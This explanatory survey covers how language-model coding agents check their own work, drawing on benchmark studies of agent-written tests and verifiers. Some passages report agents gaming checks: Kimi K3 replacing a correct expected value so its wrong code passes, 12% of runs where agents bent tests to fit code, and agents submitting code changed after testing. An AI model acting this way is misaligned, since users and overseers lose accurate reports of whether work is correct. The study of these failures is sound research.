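# Whether language-model agents verify their work against user-specified criteria

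## What it means for an agent to check its own work

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools. When asked to repair a program, it searches the files, edits some of them, runs commands and reads the output, often for dozens of steps without a person stepping in. Before reporting that the work is done, it usually checks it, most often by running tests. Users increasingly depend on those checks. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with the volume of code that agents produce, so a person who approves the work is really approving the evidence for it. The value of that evidence depends on whether the agent checked what the user asked for.

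### How an agent decides that it has finished

The software around the model, called the harness, runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead, whether or not the work has been tested.

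Any checking therefore happens inside the loop, as more tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the coding agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together. Ordinarily, the model decides when to end the run. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also describes an arrangement in which the user states a completion condition. Each time the model tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work unless the condition holds or the turns have run out.

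Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a run more exactly in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They identify the candidate, which is the earliest complete solution the agent could have submitted. The agent's checking then either exposes an error, exposes none, or gives no usable result (because of a timeout, for example). An official evaluator, which plays no part in the run, determines whether the candidate and the final version were each correct.

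In one trace, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler verifies proofs. It wrote a full proof and ran the compiler, which rejected a step in the base case. GLM-5.2 rewrote the step, compiled again without errors, confirmed that the compiled file existed and stopped. The evaluator agreed with the result.

If a user asks for a proof that compiles, the agent can easily check its work by running the compiler. Most requests come with no such tool, so the agent has to find or devise a check.

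### Where the checks come from

The user's request may state acceptance criteria, which the glossary of ISTQB, a software-testing standards body, defines as the conditions a system must satisfy before a user or customer accepts it. The request may also come with a specification, a fuller description of the required behaviour in ordinary or formal language. Some criteria can be tested by a verifier, a program that takes a finished piece of work and returns pass or fail. For criteria that no program can test, such as whether a report is clear, the user can write a rubric, a list of points that a person or another model judges one by one.

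A written specification can differ from what the user wants. Sion and April write R for the user's requirement, S for the written specification, W for assumptions about the environment and P for the program. Development succeeds if S and W together entail R, and if P satisfies S. Testing P against S checks only the second condition, so it will not find a requirement the user forgot to write down.

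An agent can also use the project itself to check its work. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) lists type checkers, linters (programs that flag suspicious code), existing tests and runtime errors as signals the agent already uses, and leaves the user to check manually whatever the model cannot infer from them. The agent can also write its own tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with the project's human-written tests, which reflect what the developers intended. A test that an agent writes on the fly is only as reliable as the model's understanding of the task, and a wrong assumption in it can do harm because the agent then works to satisfy the test instead of the request.

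A project's existing tests are mostly regression tests, because its developers wrote them before the request arrived. A regression test should pass both before and after a change, which shows that the change broke nothing. To show that the change added the new behaviour, a test must fail on the old code and pass once the change is in place.

In a run described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the agent's code looked up an authentication entry by its "unstable" key, although the task called for the stable one. The agent ran the existing tests, the type checker and the linters, and reported the change verified. Benchmarks decide whether work is correct by running hidden tests, which the agent never sees. Both hidden tests that expected the stable entry failed.

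### An invented example

Suppose a shop's order program can already export a spreadsheet, but does it badly. It turns customer number 00417 into 417, takes a minute over a large file, and silently ignores a request for a column that does not exist. (The shop and the agent here are both invented.) The owner asks an agent to fix the export and states three acceptance criteria:

- leading zeros stay in place;
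- 100,000 rows export within ten seconds;
- the program rejects any request for an unknown column.

The agent rewrites the export and adds a test. The test exports five orders, checks that this took less than ten seconds, opens the file and checks that the customer number appears as 00417. The new test and the older ones pass, and the agent reports that the export now works, but all three criteria could still be unmet.

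The agent did not test the criterion about unknown columns. The test never requests a column that does not exist, so the new code may ignore such a request just as the old code did. The agent would have found this gap if it had matched each item on the owner's list to a check.

The agent checks the speed criterion, but with too little data. Almost any code can export five rows in ten seconds, including the slow code the owner complained about. If the agent had first run its timing check on the old export, the check would have passed there too, which would have shown that it couldn't detect the slowness. Agents seldom take this precaution. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that evolve in stages, agents first confirmed that their test failed on the starting code in only 23 of the 321 cases examined.

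The agent's test misses the error with the leading zeros because the test and the code rest on the same misreading of the request. The agent took "stay in place" to mean "stay visible", so its code stores the number 417 and formats the cell to display five digits. The test checks the display, but the shop's delivery system reads the stored value and gets 417. Testing more rows would not expose the mistake, and neither would running the test on the old code, where it fails as a good test should. Only a check based on a different reading of the request can expose it.

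### The same failures in real work

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) includes real code with the first kind of gap. A model wrote a function that splits a sum of money into n shares. It handled ordinary inputs correctly, but for n = 0 it returned an empty list when the full rules required an error. The ticket did not state its edge cases, and free-form testing does not check them either.

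An agent's misreading of a requirement can also go unnoticed when the test input is easy. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote along with machine-checked proofs. One routine in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, always encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. The code passed the tests for that set, and every proof succeeded because they checked the code against a specification that was wrong. Only known-answer tests for the larger sets exposed the error.

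When an agent's tests pass but somebody else's fail, the agent's tests may have gaps or the agent may have misread the request. *TDD-Agent* (2026) calls these cases matched failures and finds that they make up most of the failures of its test-writing agent. Telling the causes apart requires examining each run. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, did this for 249 runs in which agents submitted wrong code for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to compute how structures deform. Test coverage was inadequate in 73.1% of the runs. In 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can also pass. In 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code. The categories overlap, and language models assigned the runs to them. The tasks had unusually detailed specifications, so vaguer requests might well produce more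 misreadings.

### What rigour can mean

A rigorous check must at least cover all the criteria. Programmers often use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, which is a poor guide to rigor. The five-row test above, for example, probably executes most of the export code. Sion and April cite earlier research in which line coverage correlated only weakly with the ability to find faults, once the researchers controlled for the size of the test suite. Even full coverage of the criteria is not enough, because *FeatureArc* reports that self-written tests aimed at every criterion still miss what the specification requires.

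A check needs to be able to catch wrong work. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes work that is wrong. Researchers can measure how well tests catch errors through mutation analysis, in which they plant faults in a program and count how many the tests detect.

The opposite error is a false rejection, where a check fails correct work. If the agent in the example had added a test for unknown columns that required the exact message "Unknown column: colour", a correct program with a differently worded message would have failed. An agent that trusts such a test may go on to damage correct code. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a verifier to accept every valid solution and reject invalid ones. This is harder than solving the task, which takes only one valid solution.

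It makes no sense to measure one of these errors without the other. A check that fails everything never lets a mistake through. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured both sides for test suites that models wrote from a specification alone, by running them against a correct human implementation and against wrong attempts at the same request. Suites by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed the correct implementation in 55.9% of cases, the best of four models, but failed only 13.0% of the wrong ones. GLM-5.2's suites failed 83.5% of the wrong ones and passed the correct one in 42.2% of cases. Which model tests more rigorously depends on which error the user minds more. (The figure of 13.0% comes from only seven repositories, with an interval from 1.0% to 28.9%.)

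### Hidden tests as a stand-in for the user

All such measurements need a way to decide whether work is correct, but benchmarks rarely include a real user's criteria. They use tests that a project's developers wrote, or specifications derived from those tests. SWE-bench, which set the pattern, takes its tasks from resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent's edit must pass both the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests, which pass before and after. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) still reports FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS results on private tests.

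These tests are often stricter than the request. In one task, the issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot see. When software developers screened 1,699 tasks for OpenAI, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI kept a filtered set of 500.

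SWE-bench Verified still contains flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 of its 500 tasks and found material flaws in 59.4% of those. They had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole set may be lower, but the flawed tasks they found make up about a sixth of it. One hidden test imports a function, `get_annotation`, that is not named in the issue. Another task describes one bug, but its tests cover three. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks there were broken. In one of these, the prompt specifies a single leading space, but the hidden tests require two. OpenAI notes that developers write such tests to validate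 one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Verifiers in other agent benchmarks have faults too: Yin and colleagues had to discard 45 of 267 tasks.

Hidden tests can also be too lax. *SWE-Gate* (2026) added separate tests for the kinds of constraints that code reviewers impose. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 broke at least one of these constraints. *AgentLens* (2026) describes incomplete patches that pass because no test covers the missing part.

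These defects distort any comparison between an agent's own checks and the hidden tests. If the agent's test passes and an overly strict hidden test fails, a study records a false acceptance, although the agent's test may have been right. If the hidden tests are lax, a weak self-written check looks sound. Hidden tests also differ from criteria that a user has stated, because they can depend on details the agent was never told. An agent that never tested for the wording of an unmentioned warning failed to guess a requirement, whereas the agent in the invented example had been given the rule about unknown columns.

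## Recorded runs in which agents choose their own checks

A harness can log every command an agent runs and the resulting output. Researchers can read these logs to see what the agent tested when nobody had told it what to test, and compare that with whether its work was right.

### How often agents write tests

Chen and colleagues downloaded 3,000 public runs of mini-SWE-agent, one for each of six models on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Mini-SWE-agent is a harness that gives the model little more than a command line. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the model to decide whether, when and how to test. The researchers counted the tasks in which the agent created a Python file whose name marks it as a test.

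| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The models that wrote the most tests did not solve the most tasks. GPT-5.2 created a test file in only 12 tasks and solved almost as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5. MiniMax M2 created one nearly every time and solved 54 fewer tasks than GPT-5.2. These models differ in too many other ways for us to tell from the table whether tests help. It makes more sense to compare the tasks each model solved with those it failed, but the link between writing tests and success is weak there too. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner wrote test files in 92.3% of the tasks it solved and 82.5% of those it failed, but for Kimi K2 Thinking the two figures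 were 97.5% and 97.8%.

Agents that wrote tests ran them more often on the tasks they failed, an average of 6.45 times against 4.82 on those they solved. Failed tasks would tend to have more test runs even if every test helped, because a difficult bug gives the agent more to investigate and also makes failure more likely.

The count also leaves out a lot of checking, because an agent can run a few lines of Python from the command line, or run the project's existing tests, without creating a file. So the 2.4% figure is not evidence that GPT-5.2 submits untested work.

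Chen and colleagues also found 8,796 assertions in the test files of the other five models, along with 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program, about five for every assertion. An assertion is a statement that fails if a given condition does not hold. In the invented shop, the agent could assert that the exported customer number equals "00417", or it could print the number and look at it. Printing is a sensible way to find out what a program does, but it is a weaker check because nothing fails when the value is wrong, so the agent has to notice the error itself.

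More than half of the assertions in each model's files required one exact value. Only 3.5% to 9.2% accepted a range or an approximate value, or checked that the program raised a particular error. The shop owner's rule about unknown columns would need one of these rarer checks.

### Prompts that ask for more or fewer tests

Chen and colleagues reran four of the models with altered prompts to see what happens when the amount of test writing changes. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had room to write more tests, to create at least one new test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to create any, and removed the advice about edge cases. GPT-5.2 began writing test files in 93.2% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro in 36.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking stopped in 68.0% and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner in 74.6%.

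| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

The differences in cost are statistically significant for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, but none of the differences in tasks solved is. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as much text and solved 13 fewer tasks.

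The experiment is too small to show that the agents' tests were worthless. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss of six points would matter to most users. Agents without test files could also still run the project's own tests or enter checks at the command line, so the experiment measured the effect of having more or fewer test files, not the effect of checking at all.

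GPT-5.2's total did not change, but with the new prompt it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. The new tests may have helped with some tasks and hurt with others. But each prompt had only one run per task, and a second run with the same prompt would also have changed some results. Harness versions and API providers also differed between some of the old and new runs, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the prompts alone.

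DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner's net loss on tasks where it stopped writing test files also may not be due to the missing tests. Across these 373 tasks, it failed 49 that it had previously solved and solved 28 that it had previously failed. However, its original runs with test files had succeeded 63% of the time, against 40% for those without. Selecting tasks where it had written tests therefore selects some runs that happened to go well, and a few of those would fail on a rerun under any prompt.

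### How often a check catches a wrong solution

A count of test files can't show whether a particular check caught a particular mistake. For that, a researcher has to know whether the work was right at the moment the agent checked it. Luo and colleagues found a way to establish this. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, which the agent carries out at a command line, and processed each run in four steps:

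1. Three language models act as judges. They read the log, without seeing the official result, and mark the tool call that first completes a solution. A plan or a stub does not count, but a finished program that gives wrong answers does.
2. The judges decide whether the agent's first round of checks on that solution exposed an error. The round ends when the agent starts to change the work in response.
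3. In a fresh copy of the task's environment, the researchers replay the agent's recorded commands up to the marked call. This recreates the first complete solution.
4. The official evaluator grades that solution and the agent's final version.

The replay gave a valid grade in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts. The judges were less reliable, and on 20 human-reviewed runs each one got every label on the agent's checking correct 77% to 87% of the time. Luo and colleagues reduced the noise by taking a majority vote.

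The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, although the harness's prompt never asked them to. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because even listing a directory to confirm that a file existed counted as a check, and the check counted as a pass if the file was there.

When the first solution was wrong, the checks exposed an error 61.43% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the agents detect errors, because the judges counted an error as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicted the task, whether or not the agent noticed at first. The solution was wrong in 92.65% of cases where the checks signalled an error, but right in only 51.52% of cases where they signalled none.

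When their checks exposed a real error, the agents ended with a correct solution in 49.36% of cases. This rate ranged from 23.65% for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, to 75.68% for GLM-5.2.

Agents' work after the first solution still raised the average share of correct solutions considerably, from 31.93% to 57.34%. Some of that gain came from changes to solutions that had passed their first round of checks. GPT-5.5, for example, gained 29 percentage points, only about 19 of them from repairing errors exposed in that round. The figure of 51.52% therefore describes an early round of checks, and the finished work a user receives may be somewhat better.

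### What a pass is worth

The agents' checks passed 90.25% of correct first solutions and about 38.6% of wrong ones. Because most first solutions were wrong, one that passed was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Let p be the share of first solutions that are right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a solution is right, given that it passed, is

P(right | pass) = 0.9025p / (0.9025p + 0.3857(1 − p)).

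At the study's average rate, 319 of 1,000 first solutions are right. The checks pass 288 of these and 263 of the 681 wrong ones, so 52% of the 551 solutions that pass are right. If the tasks were easier and 700 of the 1,000 solutions were right, the same checks would pass 632 right solutions and 116 wrong ones. About 85% of the passes would then be right, even though the checks would be no more rigorous.

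A failed check is less likely to indicate a wrong solution as p rises. If 319 of 1,000 solutions are right, the checks flag about 418 wrong solutions and at most 31 right ones, so roughly 93% of the flagged solutions are wrong. If 700 are right, the checks flag 184 wrong solutions and up to 68 right ones, and the share falls to about 73%. An agent that usually succeeds therefore has more reason to question a failed check before changing its code.

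These illustrative calculations apply rates averaged over ten models to a hypothetical eleventh. In practice, the rates vary with p. The four models with the best final results caught only 49% to 58% of their own wrong first solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%. The stronger models get the easy cases right, so their remaining errors are likely to be harder to find, and their lower catch rates probably don't reflect more careless testing. With GPT-5.5's own rates, a solution that passes at p = 0.7 would have about an 81% chance of being correct, instead of 85%.

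A user looking at a single piece of work rarely knows p. A pass from the agent's own checks may be good evidence on a routine request to a strong agent, but it is much weaker evidence on a task that the agent usually gets wrong.

### Training an agent to check its own attempts

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve the checking. A common way to train a weaker model (the student) is to have it imitate complete runs by a stronger one (the teacher). The student then learns from checks of the teacher's solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's.

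In their method, the student works until it has a complete solution, and then the teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same terminal and history. An added instruction tells the teacher to list the task's requirements, see which already have evidence, and test the rest. It also forbids taking the expected result from the code under test, which guards against one way the code and its test could share an error. The teacher repairs any defects and checks again. The researchers keep the run only if the official evaluator accepts the result. They then delete the instruction and train the student to imitate only the teacher's part.

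The paper also gives an example of an agent checking its own work well. The agent writes a script that waits for a database to start, including its own parser for the database's address. Before finishing, it tests the script with an address that includes a port number. The script mistakes the host and port for the database's name, the connection fails, and the agent replaces the parser.

The new training method raised success on TerminalBench 2.1 by 9.74, 16.85 and 11.61 percentage points for three Qwen3.5 models. Conventional training, in which the models imitate complete teacher runs on the same tasks, raised it by 1.12 to 8.61 points. Conventional training also damaged other skills, lowering success on SWE-bench Verified by 6.40 to 25.87 points, while the new method changed that score by between −2.20 and +4.27 points.

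Better checking accounts for only part of the gain. The trained students' better first solutions contributed 5.50 points on average, and their work after the first solution contributed 7.24, a figure that combines catching errors with fixing them. Still, this result comes from changing how agents behave, so it is better evidence that checking and repair affect success than any comparison of existing runs.

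### How the checks fall short

Luo and colleagues measured how many errors get past the agents' checks, but not why. Hamdi and colleagues investigated the reasons in a study of finite element code. They examined 249 failed submissions from six models, which attempted 17 programming tasks five times each in two harnesses. All 249 agents had checked their work in some way. Three language models labelled the weaknesses in each run's checks, and a fourth decided the 145 cases in which they disagreed.

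| Weakness | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tests leave out relevant shapes, loads, outputs or states | 182 | 73.1% |
| The agent relies on general properties that wrong code can also satisfy | 175 | 70.3% |
| The code and the expected results share an error or unsupported assumption | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changes the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changes the code after testing and submits it unchecked | 15 | 6.0% |
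| The test tolerates errors so large that it can hardly fail | 11 | 4.4% |

The first two weaknesses occurred together in 137 runs. One task asked for a program that divides a solid body into small blocks and simulates its vibration. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its code only on a cube with edges parallel to the axes. The code passed these tests but failed the evaluator's case with distorted blocks. For such a cube, many geometric terms in the calculation are zero or constant, so an error in them may not affect the result. GLM-5.2 relied on checks of general properties, such as whether a matrix that should be symmetric was symmetric, and its code also failed on distorted blocks.

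In the fourth group, the agent had a check that could have caught its error. Kimi K3 had to compute the stress in a metal that deforms permanently under load. One of its tests contained the correct expected stress, and its code gave a different number. Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that reproduced the wrong output. The revised test passed, but the unchanged code failed three of the evaluator's five cases. A stricter test would not have helped, because the agent discarded the correct answer it already had.

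The harness contributed a lot to the fifth weakness. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, a harness that Hamdi and colleagues built for the study. It accepted a submission only if the agent's latest program had run without an error, but the agent could then submit a different program. A harness could prevent this by accepting only the tested version.

A similar pattern appears in more ordinary software. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that in 75.3% of failed runs the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a stand-in, such as an internal helper function. For example, a data-merging routine passes the agent's test while the live service the user calls still behaves the old way. In the long chains of requests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 59% of such misses followed a clean local test run.

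Agents also tend to check late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,184 failed runs by seven older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Human annotators, working from a language model's draft, marked three steps in each run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no return, and around step 16 for the first visible sign. By then the agent has done a good deal of work that depends on the mistake. However, the annotators knew how each run had ended, and another attempt from the "point of no return" might have recovered.

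### Whether weak checks cause the failures

Hamdi and colleagues labelled only failed runs, so the 73.1% does not show that inadequate tests caused most of the finite element failures. Agents that succeeded may have tested just as narrowly but written correct code. Determining whether narrow tests make failure more likely would require the same labels for successful runs.

The figure is also close to circular, because the judges saw the reference solution and the cases on which the submitted code had failed. If code passes the agent's tests but fails on distorted blocks, either the agent did not test distorted blocks or it tested them incorrectly, so the judges were almost bound to find some weakness in the checks. The labels are more useful for distinguishing kinds of weakness, since a missing test and a shared misreading need different remedies.

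A gap in the tests may not be why the agent failed the task. If the agent had run the missing test, it would still have had to fix the error the test exposed, and the agents that Luo and colleagues studied fixed such errors only about half the time.

Hamdi and colleagues tried a remedy in which GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source. The pair succeeded in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 82.4% for GPT-6 Astra alone. But GPT-6 Astra alone had to answer in a single response, while the pair could run the code and revise it many times. Part of the gain, perhaps most of it, may come from the extra tries.

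*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment, which uses the same repair agent throughout and changes only the tests it receives. The agent resolved 61.2% of issues without tests and 64.1% with tests from a model trained to write them. The second figure was 6.8 points higher than with the untrained model's tests, so the agent must have resolved about 57.3% with those, fewer than with no tests. A better repair agent showed the same pattern, resolving 68.3% without tests, 72.6% with the trained model's tests and about 64.6% with the untrained model's.

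Here the quality of the tests did affect the outcome, and poor tests made it worse. This may partly explain why the prompts in Chen and colleagues' experiment had so little effect. Asking an agent for another test file produces misleading tests as well as useful ones, and their effects can cancel out.

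## Benchmarks of the ability to write a check

In some benchmarks, the agent writes only a check, which researchers then run on work they already know to be right or wrong. This measures the quality of the check separately from the agent's skill at writing and repairing code. The two are hard to separate in a recorded run.

### Writing a verifier from the task description

VerifierBench gives an agent a task's instructions and environment and asks it to write a verifier rather than carry out the task. The agent never sees a reference solution, but it can write its own solutions and test the verifier on them before submitting it. Yin and colleagues then run the verifier on hidden cases, about 22 per task, and compare its verdicts with the correct ones.

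The 222 tasks come from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95 of them, the verifier judges whether an agent called the right functions with the right arguments, for example to cancel five restaurant bookings. In 80, it judges what an agent did in a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system, and the resulting state of the data. In the other 47, it judges a patch to an open-source program.

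| Hidden case | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | 222 |
| Valid variant that differs only in presentation | Pass | 840 |
| Valid variant that does the task in another way | Pass | 504 |
| Ordinary error, such as unfinished or slightly wrong work | Fail | 2,629 |
| Attack, which exploits a gap in the check or fakes signs of success | Fail | 798 |

For each task, Yin and colleagues compute the share of valid solutions that the verifier passes and the share of invalid ones that it fails. The averages of these shares over all tasks are the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR). The score is

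TPR + TNR − 100.

GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, so its score is 67.4 + 94.6 − 100, or about 62. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0 on average, and a perfect one scores 100. A verifier that crashes or runs out of time gets no credit for that case.

Nineteen models wrote verifiers in the same harness, called Pi. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini the lowest, at 10.6. Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. They failed between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but passed only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. The averages over all 19 models show that the problem is much worse for some kinds of task:

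| What the verifier judges | Valid solutions passed | Invalid solutions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Actions in a simulated environment | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Patches to code | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Luo and colleagues found the reverse in recorded runs, where the agents' checks passed about 90% of correct first solutions and nearly 40% of wrong ones. The tasks differ, but a likelier explanation is that those agents were checking their own solutions, so wrong work passed when the solution and the check shared a misreading. In VerifierBench the verifier judges solutions it didn't write, so a misreading makes it reject correct ones.

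### Verifiers that reject everything

In the records of nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections came from verifiers that failed every hidden case for their task. Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write four more sets of verifiers and kept logs of how it wrote them. In one set, 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, and 123 accepted every valid solution.

A verifier that rejects everything has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 100, so it pulls one average down and pushes the other up. The rates for this set were 64.0% and 95.0%. Without those 75 tasks, they become

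TPR = 64.0 × 222 / 147 ≈ 97%

TNR = (95.0 × 222 − 100 × 75) / 147 ≈ 92%.

Across all tasks, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. Excluding the third of tasks with the worst failures would improve any model's results, but here it also reverses that order, leaving the verifiers slightly better at accepting valid work. It would therefore be misleading to describe them as generally too strict, since about a third of them were useless and the rest were quite good.

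How Yin and colleagues built the hidden cases probably adds to this pattern. More than half of the valid solutions differ from the reference solution only in presentation. If a verifier rejects something in the reference solution, it will usually reject those variants too, even if it would have accepted a different approach.

A user who could supply one example of acceptable work would still catch most of these broken verifiers, because they would reject it.

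The verifiers accepted few attacks, between 0.8% and 13.6% depending on the model, but this is partly because they were too strict. On the tasks in simulated environments, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted no attacks but also only 23.0% of valid solutions.

### Why the agents' own tests missed the faults

Yin and colleagues read the code and logs of 16 verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra that had rejected valid work. Each one enforced a condition that was not in the task.

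In one task, an agent working for a bank has to submit a customer's credit card application and record the reason for a closure. The agent is also allowed to look up the customer's past disputes, which doesn't change the bank's data. To catch unrelated changes to the data, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any tool not on a list of allowed tools, but the list omitted the dispute query. All nine valid hidden solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them all for making an unsupported change.

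GPT-6 Astra had tried the verifier on a solution it treated as correct, but that solution did not use the query either. The test also did not run properly. The agent had already used its 20 allowed executions in the simulated bank, so the verifier could not replay the solution and returned a fail. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its final message that it had not confirmed that a valid solution would pass, but it submitted the verifier anyway.

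In eight of the 16 cases, the agent never saw its verifier accept a complete solution. In the other eight, the agent only saw it accept complete solutions that the unjustified condition happened to allow. One of these verifiers checked repairs to Django, a Python web framework, and rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. Django keeps ordinary source code in such files, and the reference repair edits one. GPT-6 Astra's own trial patch edited `query.py`. The agent fixed several technical problems until the trial patch passed and two bad patches failed. The finished verifier then rejected all four valid patches.

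To expose this fault, the agent needed to test the verifier on a valid patch to a different file. More trial patches for `query.py` would not have exposed it. Neither would more wrong patches, because the verifier is supposed to reject those, and a rejection looks the same whether the reason is good or bad.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote a verifier for this task in another harness, Claude Code. That verifier had no ban on `__init__.py`, and it accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones. However, the agent's trial patches had again edited only `query.py`, so they would not have revealed such a ban if the verifier had contained one.

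Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent should trace each condition in its verifier back to the instructions, then try a solution that varies something the instructions leave open. They did not test whether this works. They chose the 16 verifiers to explain known failures, so the even split between the two groups can't be used to estimate how common each problem is.

Some verifiers had the opposite fault and accepted invalid solutions. One task asked for a change to a user's profile that left the name and email address alone. Claude Opus 4.8's verifier checked the new location but did not properly check that the other details were unchanged. It passed all six valid solutions, but also 12 of the 18 invalid ones. Kimi K3's verifier checked those details and passed only two invalid solutions. The missing test for unknown columns in the shop example is the same kind of gap.

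### The effects of harness and effort

The same model can write much better or worse verifiers in a different harness. Yin and colleagues compared Pi with the harness that each model's developer provides:

| Model | Developer's harness | Score in Pi | Score in developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 54.0 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 35.7 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini CLI | 14.2 | 5.0 |
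| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.6 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 52.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 52.9 | 26.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the best score of all 36 combinations of model and harness. One task shows how the harness may have helped. Opus had to write a verifier that judged whether a customer service agent had exchanged a pair of earbuds correctly. In Claude Code, Opus carried out the exchange in the simulated shop, saved the resulting data and wrote a verifier that compared each solution with that data. This verifier got all 17 hidden cases right. In the Pi harness, a missing system command prevented Opus from running its tests. The verifier it wrote there relied on an expected exchange that Opus had never carried out, and rejected all nine valid solutions.

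But being able to run tests does not always lead to a better verifier. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a verifier for the restaurant bookings that required the text of the function calls to be in JSON, which the instructions did not require. The agent's test left that text out, so the verifier passed the test, but it then rejected all seven valid solutions. In Pi, the missing command stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from completing any test, but its verifier did not require JSON and judged every case correctly.

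These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the harness, because the models also ran with different reasoning settings. For example, Opus used high effort in Claude Code, while reasoning was turned off in the Pi runs whose logs show a setting. Each model also wrote only one scored verifier per task in each harness, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Yin and colleagues tested reasoning effort separately with GPT-6 Astra. Raising it from low to high changed the score from 59.0 to 59.5 in Pi and from 60.5 to 59.2 in Claude Code. Scores for patches rose by 3.8 points in Pi and 1.4 in Claude Code, but scores for simulated environments fell by 5.4 and 3.6.

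The limit of 20 executions may explain some of that fall. In Pi, the agent tried to exceed the limit in 4 of the 127 tasks that involved running code or a simulation at low effort, and in 77 at high effort. In 30 of the 32 tasks from one benchmark, which includes the bank-card task, the high-effort agent had used all 20 executions before it first wrote the verifier, so it had none left for testing. An agent without such a limit might benefit more from the extra effort.

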